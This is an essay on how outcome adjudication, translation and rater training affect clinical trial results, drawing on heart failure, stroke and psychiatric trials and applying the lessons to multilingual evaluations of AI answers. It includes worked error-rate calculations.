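The choice of verdicts mattered in PARAGON-HF, which compared sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone. The drug's benefit narrowly missed statistical significance with the committee's verdicts, but was nominally significant with the hospitals' verdicts and when experts re-judged the admissions by how probable heart failure was. At the DCRI workshop, the cardiologist Chris O'Connor gave CHARM-Preserved as a second example. He thought that using the hospitals' verdicts would probably have led to approval of candesartan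 for a common form of heart failure. These examples deserve some caution because people looked for them after disappointing results, and almost any change in the count can alter the significance of a result close to the threshold.

Committees confirmed a smaller share of heart failure admissions from Latin America than from elsewhere, but a similar share of cardiovascular deaths. The lower share could reflect looser diagnosis, less complete paperwork or information lost in translation, but we can't tell which from the rates alone. The regional difference did not appear to change the treatment effects.

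### Why the treatment effect hardly moves

A short calculation explains why so many changed verdicts have so little effect. Suppose that a share *p* of the patients in one arm really have the event. A rater with miss rate θ and false-alarm rate φ will record events in a share

p(1 − θ) + (1 − p)φ = φ + p(1 − φ − θ)

of that arm. The other arm has its own *p* but, if the raters are blinded, the same φ and θ. When the analyst subtracts one arm from the other, the φ standing alone cancels, which leaves

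measured difference = true difference × (1 − φ − θ)

Kahan and colleagues consider a treatment whose true effect is to lower the event rate by 20 percentage points. On average, the trial will show a reduction of 18 points if both error rates are 5%, and 14 points if both are 15%. A perfect committee could therefore add only two points to the effect measured by hospitals with 5% error rates, and most trials are too small to detect that difference.

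In stroke trials, adjudication made little difference to the estimated treatment effect on average. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reviews twelve studies, including the authors' earlier meta-analysis of 15 trials with 69,560 participants. The meta-analysis calculated the ratio between the treatment effects based on the committee's and the local investigators' verdicts, with a ratio above 1 meaning a larger benefit under the committee's. The pooled ratio was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.09). A Cochrane review of 47 trials from all areas of medicine, also described in the paper, found a ratio of 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04). The stroke result is weakened by missing data, since another 74 trials looked eligible but did not supply any.

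This cancellation occurred in the POINT trial. The hospitals counted 129 patients with a major event in the clopidogrel group and 170 in the placebo group, while the adjudicators counted 121 and 160. Adjudication lowered both counts by about 6%, so the hazard ratio (the rate of events under clopidogrel divided by the rate under placebo) barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75.

Adjudication also lowered the event counts, as it did more widely. Across the 15 stroke trials, it lowered by about 9% the odds that a patient was counted as having an event. That does little harm to a comparison between two arms, but it matters more for a truthfulness score for one language, which is more like the event rate in a single arm.

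### When the committee finds more events

Adjudication can increase the number of recorded events. In the PURSUIT trial, a computer search flagged 5,005 patients, nearly half of those enrolled, and the committee decided that 1,415 of them had suffered a heart attack after enrolling. Hospitals had reported only 599 of those heart attacks, along with 167 others that the committee rejected.

*Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments* explains why the committee and the hospitals often disagreed despite using the same written definition. Of the 816 heart attacks that only the committee recorded, a third were raised enzymes with no symptoms and no change in the heart tracing, and another quarter were enzyme rises after bypass surgery. Doctors often call these "enzyme leaks" and are reluctant to tell a patient that they amount to a heart attack. When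 only the hospital recorded a heart attack, its most common mistake was counting the one that had brought the patient into the trial.

The extra events weakened the result. The hospitals counted deaths or heart attacks within 30 days in 8.1% of patients on eptifibatide and 10.0% on placebo, a relative reduction of 19.0% (P = 0.0007). The committee counted them in 14.2% and 15.7%, a reduction of 9.6% (P = 0.042). The committee's count of heart attacks alone was higher than the hospitals' by 5.8 percentage points in the placebo group and 6.4 points in the eptifibatide group, so the drug did not prevent the additional events.

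The heart attacks that only the committee recorded were still linked to higher mortality. *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments* reports that 5.4% of these patients died between 30 days and six months, compared with 2.1% of patients with no recorded heart attack. An endpoint can help predict a patient's prognosis and still be a poor test of a particular drug. The paper concludes that the definition may have counted too many small enzyme rises as heart attacks.

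PURSUIT is also one of the few trials where we can see how a single committee's adjudication affects a comparison between regions. The rates below are calculated from the counts that Mahaffey and colleagues report.

| Region | Heart attacks by the hospitals' count | Heart attacks by the committee's count |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 6.0% | 11.6% |
| Latin America | 5.5% | 11.6% |
| Western Europe | 7.5% | 12.5% |
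| Eastern Europe | 8.7% | 17.7% |

The small gap between North America and Latin America disappeared, while the gap between North America and Eastern Europe grew from 2.7 to 6.1 points. The committee's figures may still be wrong, even though the same people applied the same rule everywhere, because they relied on enzyme tests from local laboratories and so didn't have the same evidence for every region. When cardiologists later reviewed the additional heart attacks, they were most likely to doubt those from Eastern Europe and Latin America. Mahaffey and colleagues admit that nobody knows what difference it makes when North American doctors judge cases from elsewhere.

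### Which cases to review, and how many raters to use

In many trials, a site doctor screens all patients, and the committee reviews only the suspected events. If PURSUIT's committee had reviewed only the events that hospitals reported, it would have missed 58% of the heart attacks it eventually recorded.

Kahan and colleagues argue that this two-stage review is usually a bad bargain. An event now counts only if both the site doctor and the committee say so. If their mistakes are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is the product of the two separate rates, which is very low. But a real event drops out if either of them misses it, so the combined miss rate is

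θ(site) + θ(committee) − θ(site) × θ(committee)

Suppose the committee has false-alarm and miss rates of 5%, while site doctors have a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 15%. If the committee reviews only the events that site doctors report, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.5% and the miss rate is 19.25%. A true difference of 20 percentage points would then appear as 16, compared with 18 if the committee judged every patient and 15 if site doctors judged alone. The second stage therefore helps, but its reasoning is odd because it treats site doctors as unreliable when they report an event and reliable when they don't. Kahan and colleagues recommend that sites send the committee every case they can't definitely rule out.

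Asking a second rater to check only the answers that a first rater marked false follows the same scheme. This will catch answers wrongly marked false, but not false answers that the first rater missed.

The number of raters matters too. If one rater has a false-alarm rate of 10%, three raters who vote independently will produce a false alarm only when at least two of them err on the same case. The probability is

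3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%. In simulations with error rates of 20%, Kahan and colleagues found that moving from one rater to three raised a trial's chance of detecting a real effect from 40.1% to 55.9% when the correlation between raters was 0.10. When it was 0.90, the chance went from 39.6% to 39.7%.

Published agreement statistics for medical raters tend to exceed 0.5, and Kahan and colleagues infer that more than three raters will rarely be worth paying for. That may be slightly too pessimistic. Shared mistakes limit the value of a larger panel, but agreement statistics don't separate them from shared correct answers. If half the cases are events, two raters who each err independently on 10% of cases will have a kappa of 0.64, yet a majority vote with a third such rater would cut the error rate to 2.8%.

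When it is unclear whether site or central raters are better, Kahan and colleagues suggest a vote among one site rater and two central raters, which did reasonably well in all their scenarios. They are less sure about committee meetings, because discussion can correct an individual's mistake but can also let a dominant member decide for all three.

### When the hospital knows the treatment

The calculation above assumes that φ and θ are equal in both arms. In an open-label trial, where doctors know which treatment each patient received, a doctor who believes in the new drug may hesitate to record an event in a patient taking it. The errors then no longer cancel, and they can make an ineffective drug look beneficial.

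Simulations by Godolphin and colleagues show that misclassification affects trial results much more when the errors favour one arm. In five real stroke trials, misclassifying between 1.9% and 6% of participants in this way was enough to make the results with and without adjudication differ. With errors spread evenly over both arms, a trial of 5,000 patients with a 20% event rate and a relative risk of 0.82 could misclassify 64.9% of its events before it missed the treatment effect.

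The evidence from actual trials is less dramatic. In the Cochrane review, adjudication appeared to change results more when site doctors were unblinded, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Site doctors knew the treatment in six of the 15 stroke trials, and those trials showed no sign of bias either, though most had fairly objective endpoints.

Cancer trials are a harder test, because they are often open-label and someone has to judge from scans whether a tumour has grown. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared assessments by local doctors and central reviewers in 114 reports. Local doctors saw a slightly larger benefit in the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, with a ratio of hazard ratios of 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98). If central reviewers arrived at a hazard ratio of 0.60, local doctors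 would typically arrive at 0.57. The two groups did not differ on the share of patients whose tumours shrank. The true bias could be larger, because only 92 of the 149 reports in which both groups had assessed progression gave both results.

A blinded committee does not fully remove bias if unblinded doctors choose which cases it sees, as they did in five of the stroke trials, because the doctors' expectations still shape the result. Evaluators of AI answers can hide from raters which model wrote an answer, but not which language it is in.

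### Costs and benefits

Adjudication is expensive. Godolphin and colleagues estimated that it cost between about £2,700 and £136,000 per trial in nine stroke trials, or roughly £2,300 for each verdict that changed. It did not change the conclusion of any stroke trial they reviewed. They suggest that trials with blinded site doctors can often do without a committee, but that investigators running open-label trials should be more cautious about dropping one.

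Defenders of central adjudication mention benefits that don't show up in the treatment effect. Site doctors may take more care if they know that someone will check their work. A committee can spot a hospital that needs more training, and its involvement reassures regulators and clinical staff. At the DCRI workshop, Scott Solomon argued that central review enforces one definition of an endpoint, which is difficult when hundreds of doctors apply it separately.

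The value of adjudication depends on the endpoint. Site doctors and adjudicators agreed on about nine strokes in ten. In the ENOS trial, they agreed only 54% of the time on whether treatment had caused a serious side effect, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. Judgments about cause leave far more room for local habits. Agreement on whether a misleading statement in a chatbot's answer counts as false probably falls between these two cases.

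Disagreement can also come from a faulty reporting form. In POINT, adjudicators and hospitals agreed on only 58.3% of deaths from blocked blood vessels. The organisers had added this category to the protocol in 2011 but forgot to add it to the hospitals' reporting form, so site doctors could not choose it.

The strongest argument against committees is still that they work from incomplete files. A site doctor has spoken to the patient and listened to her lungs, and little of that reaches the committee. Under a strict rule, the committee then records no event whenever the required evidence is missing. Wandel and colleagues favour looser criteria that leave room for clinical judgement, and given how the rejected patients fared, that seems right for heart failure. However, looser criteria rely more on the individual reviewer, which the written definition was supposed to prevent.

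### Who enrolled, and who took the drug

TOPCAT tested spironolactone against placebo in patients with heart failure whose hearts still pumped out a normal share of their blood. The drug did not significantly reduce the combined rate of cardiovascular death, aborted cardiac arrest and admission for heart failure. Pfeffer (2015) reports in *Regional Variation in TOPCAT* that when the investigators split the results by region, the placebo group's event rate in the Americas differed about fourfold from that in Russia and Georgia, an unusually large gap.

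Patients in Russia and Georgia had the lower rate, and blood tests suggested that many of them had mild heart failure or none, which is an enrolment problem. A committee that reads the files of suspected events never sees the patients who had no event, so it has little chance of noticing that they were not very ill when they enrolled.

Some Russian patients assigned to spironolactone also seem not to have taken it. The body converts the drug into canrenone, which a laboratory can detect in blood. Researchers tested samples taken a year into the trial from 206 North American and 160 Russian patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT* reports that, among those assigned to spironolactone, 30% of the Russian patients had no detectable canrenone, compared with 3% of those from the United States and Canada.

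The hazard ratio was 0.82 (0.69 to 0.98) in the Americas, a statistically significant benefit, and 1.10 (0.79 to 1.51) in Russia and Georgia. Missed doses can explain only part of this gap. If a drug lowers the event rate by 18% and 30% of patients don't take it, the hazard ratio should still be about 0.87. The rest may come from patients who did not have the disease, or from chance, since the difference between the regions was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

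A multilingual evaluation can fail in a similar way before any rater sees an answer, for instance if the Korean prompts went to an older version of the model than the French ones. Even if a panel then judged every answer correctly, the difference it found between the languages would be weak evidence of how truthful the model is in each.

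## Should one panel read translations, or should each language have its own panel?

Evaluators can translate AI answers from several languages for one central panel, or recruit a separate panel for each language. Stroke researchers have tried both approaches on filmed interviews with patients. Raters agreed well with each other either way, but neither approach showed that they held patients in different countries to the same standard. For comparing languages, it seems safest to use a separate panel for each language and have each panel also judge some translated answers from the other languages.

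### Grading disability from a conversation

Most stroke trials measure recovery with the modified Rankin Scale. A trained rater talks to the patient, or to someone who knows them well, and picks a grade.

| Grade | Condition of the patient |
|---|---|
| 0 | No symptoms |
| 1 | Some symptoms, but still does everything they did before |
| 2 | Has given up some activities, but needs no help |
| 3 | Needs some help, but can walk without another person |
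| 4 | Cannot walk without another person's help |
| 5 | Bedridden, or needs constant nursing |
| 6 | Dead |

John Rankin published five of these grades in 1957. According to *Reliability of the modified Rankin Scale in clinical practice of stroke units*, grades 0 and 6 date from 1988.

The traditional interview has no fixed questions, and raters often disagree. Taylor-Rowan, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Assessment for Acute Stroke Trials*, give a pooled kappa of 0.62, but warn that it may be as low as 0.25 in trials with many hospitals. McArthur (2013), in *Improving efficiency in Stroke Trials*, describes cases that divided a committee of experienced raters. They disagreed about whether someone who still paints after a stroke, but paints worse, has lost an activity, and whether a patient is disabled if only the law stops them from driving. The committee decided that a legal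 ban alone did not count as a disability. That was fairly easy to settle because all the hospitals were in the United Kingdom and had similar laws, but an international panel would have to consider each country's rules.

### Translating interviews between Mandarin and English

McArthur's pilot study used 60 interviews filmed in Mandarin and nine filmed in English. Each video came with a transcript in the other language. Five raters in Beijing graded the Mandarin interviews without transcripts, and five in Glasgow graded them with the English transcripts. For the English interviews, the two teams swapped roles.

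Weighted kappa was 0.91 for raters who shared the patient's language and 0.89 for those who relied on a transcript. A journal article from the same project, *Improving the efficiency of stroke trials* (2013), gives the transcript figure as 0.90 for 89 interviews, apparently because it counts 20 of them twice. Each of those 20 had one transcript by a clinician certified in the scale and another by a linguist with no medical training, and weighted kappa was 0.91 with either transcript.

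These statistics measure how well raters agreed when they all had the same version of an interview, not whether the translation was right. Suppose a woman says in Mandarin that she can no longer cycle to the market, so her son does the shopping. If the translated transcript mentions only that her son does the shopping, all five Glasgow raters may assume that he always has and agree on a better grade than the one the Beijing raters all give her.

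To catch such a mistake, researchers have to compare the grades that the same interview received in each version. McArthur compared only the overall distributions of grades, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.896). That test misses errors that offset each other. If three patients graded 1, 2 and 3 in Mandarin were graded 2, 3 and 1 in English, every grade would have changed but the distribution would be identical. The test could also miss a small shift in one direction, because it doesn't pair each patient's grades, and grades vary far more between patients than between translations.

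Even a comparison of matched grades would not have shown whether a difference came from the translation or the raters, because Beijing raters judged one version of each interview and Glasgow raters judged the other.

The Glasgow raters could also watch the patient on video, which gave them some protection against a bad transcript. Someone who reads a translated chatbot answer usually has only the translation to judge from.

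### Rewording interviews in plain English

McArthur then added a translation step to CARS, a "virtual" stroke trial in which 14 British hospitals filmed interviews with 370 patients for a central committee to grade. Sixty interviews, half from Scotland and half from England and Wales, went to a "translator" in the other area. The translator dictated a plain English version of the dialogue, without colloquialisms, and this recording replaced the original sound. At least a year after the first grading, four raters graded each modified clip. Weighted kappa was 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the originals.

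The web system worked in this experiment, with no technical failures. The median grade was 1.5 for the original clips and 2 for the modified ones, but the distributions again did not differ significantly. The experiment couldn't test translation between languages, because everyone spoke English. McArthur asked the translators for "clear and unambiguous statements" of what people had said, but a translator who follows that instruction has to settle ambiguities that the raters are supposed to judge.

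The conference abstract *Translation and Central Adjudication of Modified Rankin Scale Assessments in Acute Stroke* (McArthur, Xing and colleagues, 2013) concludes that multilingual trials may use centrally graded interviews. The thesis is more cautious and recommends larger studies in more languages, which seems right given only one language pair and nine English interviews.

Trials have adopted the method anyway. The University of Glasgow's *Improving assessment of stroke outcomes for clinical trials and health services audit* reports that the CARS service, which translates interviews when needed, supported 5,500 assessments for 11 trials in 23 countries between August 2013 and December 2020. CARS charges £50 to £75 per reviewer for each assessment, so a three-person panel costs £150 to £225 per interview.

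### Local-language panels in nine countries

The PRECIOUS trial tested whether an antibiotic, an anti-sickness drug and paracetamol could prevent complications in older patients after a stroke. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (Sluis, de Jonge and colleagues, 2025) explains how the trial graded recovery in nine European countries. Raters at each site interviewed patients 90 days after the stroke and recorded the conversation, usually on video. Three adjudicators from the same country, who did not know the patient's treatment, then graded the recording separately, and the trial used the median of their grades. The organisers chose adjudicators from each country so that they would speak the language of the interview.

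The panel's median grade matched the site rater's for 74.2% of 1,117 survivors (kappa 0.68, weighted kappa 0.92). Agreement was highest for patients the panel put in grade 5 (87.3%) and lowest for those in grade 2 (59.0%), where raters have to decide whether someone has given up an activity. The three adjudicators were unanimous on only 54.9% of patients.

None of the drugs had a clear effect with either set of grades. For paracetamol, for example, the odds ratio for a worse outcome was 1.15 with the site raters' grades and 1.19 with the panels'. Sluis and colleagues acknowledge that a trial in which no treatment worked cannot show whether the extra grading helps to detect an effective one. *Comparison of Local and Centrally Adjudicated Modified Rankin Scale Scores* reports a similar result from another trial of stroke drugs. Shawkat, Barreto and colleagues (2025) found a weighted kappa of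 0.87 between site and central grades, and the trial's conclusions did not change. They suggest that trials with blinded site raters may not need central grading.

Sluis and colleagues also found no difference between countries in how often the panel disagreed with the site rater. This doesn't show that all nine countries applied the same standard, because nobody graded recordings from more than one country. If raters in one country gave grade 3 to anyone whose family had taken over the cooking, and raters in another gave it only to patients who were unable to cook, the panel and site raters could still agree equally often in both countries.

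Even if the weighted kappa of 0.92 had come from raters in different countries, those raters could still have differed considerably in how severely they graded. On a scale from 0 to 5, quadratic weighting gives 96% credit for two grades that are one step apart. Suppose two panels graded the same 1,117 patients, and the second put 30% of them one grade higher than the first and none lower. If the patients were spread over the grades as they were in PRECIOUS, weighted kappa between the panels would still be about 0.93. Evaluators who compare panels should therefore also report the average difference between the panels' scores.

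A difference in severity between countries would largely cancel out of the drug comparison in PRECIOUS, but it would still affect a claim that patients recover better in one country than in another.

### When many countries grade the same interviews

The certification test for the Rankin scale provides some of the evidence that PRECIOUS lacks. Quinn (2010), in *Improving outcome assessment for clinical trials in stroke*, analysed test results from raters in 30 countries who graded the same filmed interviews. The interviews were in English and were dubbed into seven languages, including French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

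Results differed significantly between countries (P < 0.0001). French raters who passed had a kappa of 0.83 with one another but only 0.52 with the correct grades, which two experts had set. For Italian raters, the figures were 0.62 and 0.38. Quinn concludes that in some countries the raters were consistent but inaccurate. Raters from countries where English is the native language did about as well as those from other countries.

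The figures for individual countries need some caution. French agreement with the correct grades was higher (0.64) before Quinn removed the few raters who failed, although one would expect removing them to raise it. The initial test also had only five interviews, so a shared mistake on one of them, perhaps caused by the dubbing, could lower a country's score a lot. Dubbing evidently doesn't always cause problems, since Spanish and Portuguese raters who passed had kappas of 0.90 and 0.91 with the correct grades. But Quinn's results show that a panel can agree internally while departing from the intended standard, and PRECIOUS had no way to detect this.

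### What translation does to AI answers

If an English-speaking panel compares Korean answers with English ones, only the Korean answers are translated, so any translation errors count against Korean alone. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients in both arms may need a translator, so translation errors usually affect both sides of the comparison.

Suppose 10% of the answers are false in each language. Translation makes 3% of the true Korean answers false and accidentally corrects 5% of the false ones. A panel that makes no mistakes would then find errors in

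0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 95% = 12.2%

of the Korean answers and 10% of the English ones. The bias can also go the other way. If translation spoils only 0.5% of the true answers and corrects 20% of the false ones, the panel will find errors in about 8.5% of the Korean answers, and the model will look more truthful in Korean than in English.

Translators can correct errors without meaning to. If a Korean answer garbles the name of a medicine, the translator may recognise the intended drug and write its usual English name. Translators can also add errors, for instance by turning "every other day" into "every day". More subtly, they can lose qualifying words. If "this may cause bleeding" becomes "this causes bleeding", raters can't tell that the model made the weaker claim.

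Good agreement among raters does not show that a translation is reliable, because rewriting can itself make raters agree. MR CLEAN, another stroke trial, is a possible example. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* describes how a research nurse telephoned the trial's 500 patients and wrote up the interviews, and neurologists graded her reports. Their grades differed from the original ones in 10.6% of cases, compared with 25.8% in PRECIOUS. Sluis and colleagues suggest that a written report leaves less room for interpretation than a video, in which a patient may claim to be fine while visibly struggling.

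The nurse had also decided what to write down, so her view of the patient may have influenced the neurologists' grades. Other explanations are possible, since PRECIOUS had many more adjudicators, and agreement did not rise when McArthur's translators reworded the CARS interviews. But if a translator has already decided what an unclear answer means, agreement among readers of the translation is poor evidence that they understood the original.

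Researchers have a thorough procedure for checking questionnaire translations. Two people translate the text independently and agree on a joint version, two others translate it back, and a committee reviews the differences before a trial run. McArthur rejected this procedure for patient interviews because there are too many interviews and each is different. AI answers pose the same difficulty, since evaluators can translate a test question carefully once (though this can also change the question, as a later section explains), but every model they test will produce new answers to it.

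Local-language panels avoid these problems because they read what the model wrote. They are also more likely to know whether a law, a clinic or a telephone number exists. Local knowledge mattered even in McArthur's small study, where Chinese interviewees often treated cycling, housework and caring for relatives as signs of independence, while British interviewees were more likely to mention driving or public transport. A rater in Glasgow might not realise that giving up cycling can mean a significant loss of independence for a patient in Beijing.

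Besides applying a single standard, a central panel may be less influenced by expectations about how well the model handles Korean. If evaluators reword the English answers too, as McArthur's translators did with the CARS interviews, raters may not be able to tell which language an answer came from.

### Combining the two designs

Local-language panels are usually enough to rank models within one language. To compare error rates between languages, evaluators can use several methods to show the answers to the same raters or to connect separate panels.

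| Arrangement | What could create a false gap between languages |
|---|---|
| One panel reads translations | Errors that translators add or correct, and gaps in the panel's local knowledge |
| Each language has its own panel | One panel is stricter |
| Bilingual raters read the originals | Raters are stricter in one of their languages |
| Local-language panels also judge a translated subset | Bad translations in the subset that look like a difference in severity |

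Bilingual raters can judge the original answers in both languages, so no translation is needed and the same people rate both sets. They may still notice more errors in the language they know better, or forgive clumsy phrasing in the other. They are also hard to find for some pairs, such as Basque and Korean, although evaluators could recruit Basque–English and Korean–English raters and compare the two languages indirectly through English.

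A cheaper use of bilingual raters is to check the translations. Each rater would judge both versions of the same answer, far enough apart in time that they don't just repeat their first verdict. McArthur left at least two months between the gradings when an interview had two transcripts. If bilingual raters mark more errors in the translations than in the originals, the translator is the likely cause, since the raters are the same. McArthur missed a chance to have the many bilingual raters in Beijing grade the Mandarin interviews both with their original sound and from the English transcript alone.

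International school tests also combine national and shared scoring. TIMSS (2024), which tests pupils in mathematics and science, trains scorers from each country and measures how consistently they score within a country, over time and between countries. The OECD's *Coding Reliability Studies* (2014) describes a similar approach for PISA, another such test, in which national coders follow common guides and an international review checks their coding.

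Evaluators of AI answers could do something similar by having local-language panels judge every answer in its original language and translating a subset for the other panels. The subset should be a random sample, not just the answers the first panel marked false. Evaluators can then compare both panels' judgements of the same answers to adjust for differences in severity, using methods covered in a later section.

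Translating the subset in both directions helps evaluators tell whether one panel is stricter or the translations added mistakes. Suppose a Korean panel reads French answers in translation and marks more errors in them than a French panel does. If the Korean panel also marks more errors in the Korean answers, which it reads in the original, strictness is the more likely explanation. If each panel marks more errors than the other only when it reads translations, the translations are the more likely cause.

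## Does training bring raters in different countries to one standard?

Organisers of psychiatric trials usually train their raters and test them against experts' scores. Training makes raters more consistent and brings most of them closer to the experts. There is much less evidence that it brings raters in different countries to the same standard, because few studies have compared countries. Passing the same test does not show that two groups share a standard, since both can pass even if one is stricter than the other.

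Most of this research concerns the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), the usual measure in schizophrenia trials. After an interview of 30 to 50 minutes, a clinician scores 30 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). Seven are "positive" symptoms such as delusions, seven are "negative" ones such as blunted emotion, and 16 are general problems such as anxiety and guilt. Each symptom has a definition, a list of the information to base the score on, and a description of every score. *COSMIN systematic review and meta-analysis of the measurement properties* (Geck, Roithmeier and colleagues, 2025) counts 180 of these descriptions and notes that only very experienced raters know them by heart.

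### From eligibility to retesting

West, Daniel and colleagues (2014) found no accepted standard for training raters in psychiatric and neurological trials, so they proposed general guidelines. These leave many details open, but together with the practice of particular trials they give roughly this sequence:

1. **Eligibility.** The sponsor decides how much experience raters need. In the programme that Khan and colleagues describe, raters had to be psychiatrists, psychologists with a doctorate, or psychologists with a master's degree and a year's relevant experience. West and colleagues suggest that people who fall short score patients alongside a certified colleague until that colleague vouches for them in writing.
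2. **Teaching.** A trainer explains the scale and its items. Opler, Yavorsky and Daniel (2017) give the main rules for the PANSS. Raters should read the descriptions literally, choose the highest grade whose conditions the patient fully meets, and usually count only the past week. A fight four weeks ago does not add to the score for hostility.
3. **A recorded interview.** The rater watches a film and scores every item.
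4. **Feedback.** The trainer reveals the gold score for each item and explains it. In Khan and colleagues' programme, four or five experts scored each film separately and then settled the gold scores together.
5. **A pass mark.** That programme required an intraclass correlation of 0.80 with the gold scores, plus other criteria for items and scales.
6. **A supervised interview.** Scoring a film doesn't show whether a rater can get the necessary information from a patient. Kobak, Lipsitz and colleagues (2005), in *A new approach to rater training and certification in a multicenter clinical trial*, had 46 raters interview depressed patients while a trainer observed remotely. Anyone who failed could try twice more, each time with a trainer who did not know the earlier results. Three raters failed all three attempts and could not rate patients in the trial.
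7. **Retesting.** Raters' standards may drift, so some trials test them again. The protocol of *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* has a coordinator score each rater's interviews independently until they agree more than 80% of the time, and repeats the check every four to six months.

West and colleagues do not recommend a particular pass mark and let organisers set the required level of agreement after raters have submitted their scores. Organisers could then choose a mark that enough raters reach, which would make a certificate less informative. If a rater fails a retest halfway through a trial, nobody knows how far to trust the scores that rater has already given. West and colleagues ask sponsors to decide in advance what they will do if this happens.

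Several members of West's committee worked for companies that train raters. Opler, Yavorsky and Daniel, who did much of the PANSS research, also worked for training or data-quality firms.

### What training improves

Jeglic, Kobak and colleagues (2007) trained 109 raters from 14 countries to use two scales for depression and anxiety (*A novel approach to rater training and certification in multinational trials*). The raters took an online course, then practised interviewing patients in small groups that shared a language, while an expert watched. Translators helped when no trainer spoke the language. The average score rose from 14.59 to 17.83 on a 20-question test of the scoring rules, and from 10.25 to 11.31 for interviewing. Both gains were statistically significant, but neither test measures whether raters in different countries would give the same patient the same score.

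Practice with films seems to bring raters closer to the experts. In *Evaluation of standardized rater training for the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale* (Müller-Siecheneder, Rossbach and colleagues, 1998), clinicians who hardly knew the PANSS attended five weekly sessions. After three, about 80% came close enough to the experts' total score, though only about 70% did so for negative symptoms. In *Improvement of inter-rater reliability of PANSS items and subscales*, Müller and Wetzel (1998) trained two groups of psychiatrists. After three sessions, weighted kappa with the experts exceeded 0.60 on 80% of the items.

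Beginners may need supervised interviews as well. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* describes a pilot study with 12 people who had never used the PANSS. Their agreement with an expert rose from an ICC of 0.19 to 0.52, a large gain but still a mediocre result. They took a course on CD-ROM, but their interviewing improved only after an expert watched them interview and gave them feedback.

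These are before-and-after comparisons, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test. Opler and colleagues concede that properly controlled comparisons of training methods are rare, because sponsors are reluctant to use different methods within one trial.

Studies of language exams suggest that training improves raters' consistency more than it reduces differences in their severity. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998), eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters marked essays for an English placement test. Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be stricter and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap and made most raters more consistent, but they still differed significantly in severity. *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* reports that eleven teachers who assessed pupils' spoken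 English became more consistent after training, but the differences in severity between them grew.

Both studies are small and examine individual raters rather than countries. If raters of AI answers respond to training in the same way, it will help them rank models within a language but may do little to improve comparisons of error rates between languages.

### When raters in several countries score the same interview

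In *Rater Training for a Multi-Site, International Clinical Trial*, Sajatovic, Gaur and colleagues (2011) tested 194 raters from 16 countries, who spoke 20 languages between them, before a bipolar disorder trial. The raters took an online course and scored two films of American clinicians interviewing depressed patients.

| Scale | Kappa, film A | Kappa, film B |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton (depression) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
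| Montgomery–Åsberg (depression) | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Young (mania) | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Agreement did not differ significantly by country, English proficiency or clinical experience. This is encouraging, but the study averaged about twelve raters per country and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Agreement was lower for film B on every scale, so certifying raters on film A alone would have overstated their reliability. Their scores differed from the gold scores on symptoms such as sadness, inner tension and irritability.

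De Fries, Liechti and colleagues (2020), in *Global inter-rater reliability, scale validity, and local perception*, compared the PANSS scores of 281 raters from India, Romania, Russia and the United States with gold scores and found differences between countries. Agreement was at least 80% in every country on eight items, but fell below 60% in at least one country on ten others. The items with poor agreement were the ones that raters had described as problematic with their own patients, which suggests that they understood the symptoms differently and were not simply careless. Most of the researchers worked for ProPhase, a company that trains raters.

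In *Inter-rater reliability of the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale* (Schützwohl, Jarosz-Nowak and colleagues, 2003), university researchers at five European sites rated symptoms after brief training. They often disagreed about how severe a symptom was, but seemed able to judge whether it was present. They also agreed well on subscale totals. Disagreements on single items can cancel out in a total, so good agreement on totals doesn't show that raters used each item in the same way.

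### Six regions, thirteen films and one scale

Khan and colleagues examined each item separately. Between 2007 and 2011, each of their 1,169 raters had scored one of 13 ProPhase films of actors playing American patients. The raters came from East Asia, India, Northern Europe, Southern Europe, Russia and Ukraine, and the United States.

Agreement looked excellent everywhere, with ICCs for the total score ranging from 0.973 in Northern Europe to 0.990 in the United States. These are average-measures ICCs, which run high because they measure the reliability of many raters' average score. If the Northern European figure is for the average of all 126 raters there, the ICC for a single rater is only about 0.22. *Baseline Clinical Characterization of Participants in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* reports a more useful figure for its own raters, the absolute agreement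 between a single trainee and the gold standard, which exceeded 0.8 on every key measure.

Scores for individual items differed much more. Southern European raters scored grandiosity 2.10 on average, while American raters scored it 3.34. Such a gap might only mean that the Southern Europeans had watched less severely ill patients. Differential item functioning (DIF) means, more narrowly, that two groups score an item differently even though the quality measured is the same. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from "impact", a plain difference between groups, and stresses the need to compare like with like.

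Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, describe a test for this. For the PANSS, it works as follows:

1. Add up each rater's scores on a subscale, such as the seven positive symptoms.
2. Group together raters who gave the same or similar totals.
3. Within each group, compare how Southern European and American raters scored one item.
4. Combine the comparisons and check whether the overall difference is larger than chance would explain.

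The arithmetic is easiest if raters only have to say whether grandiosity is present. Suppose 200 raters gave low totals and 200 gave high ones, with half of each group from either region:

| Total score | American: present / absent | Southern European: present / absent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 20 / 80 | (40 × 80) / (60 × 20) = 2.67 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 60 / 40 | (80 × 40) / (20 × 60) = 2.67 |

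An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. To combine the groups, the analyst divides each product by the number of raters in its group and adds up the results above and below the line:

(3,200/200 + 3,200/200) / (1,200/200 + 1,200/200) = 32/12 = 2.67

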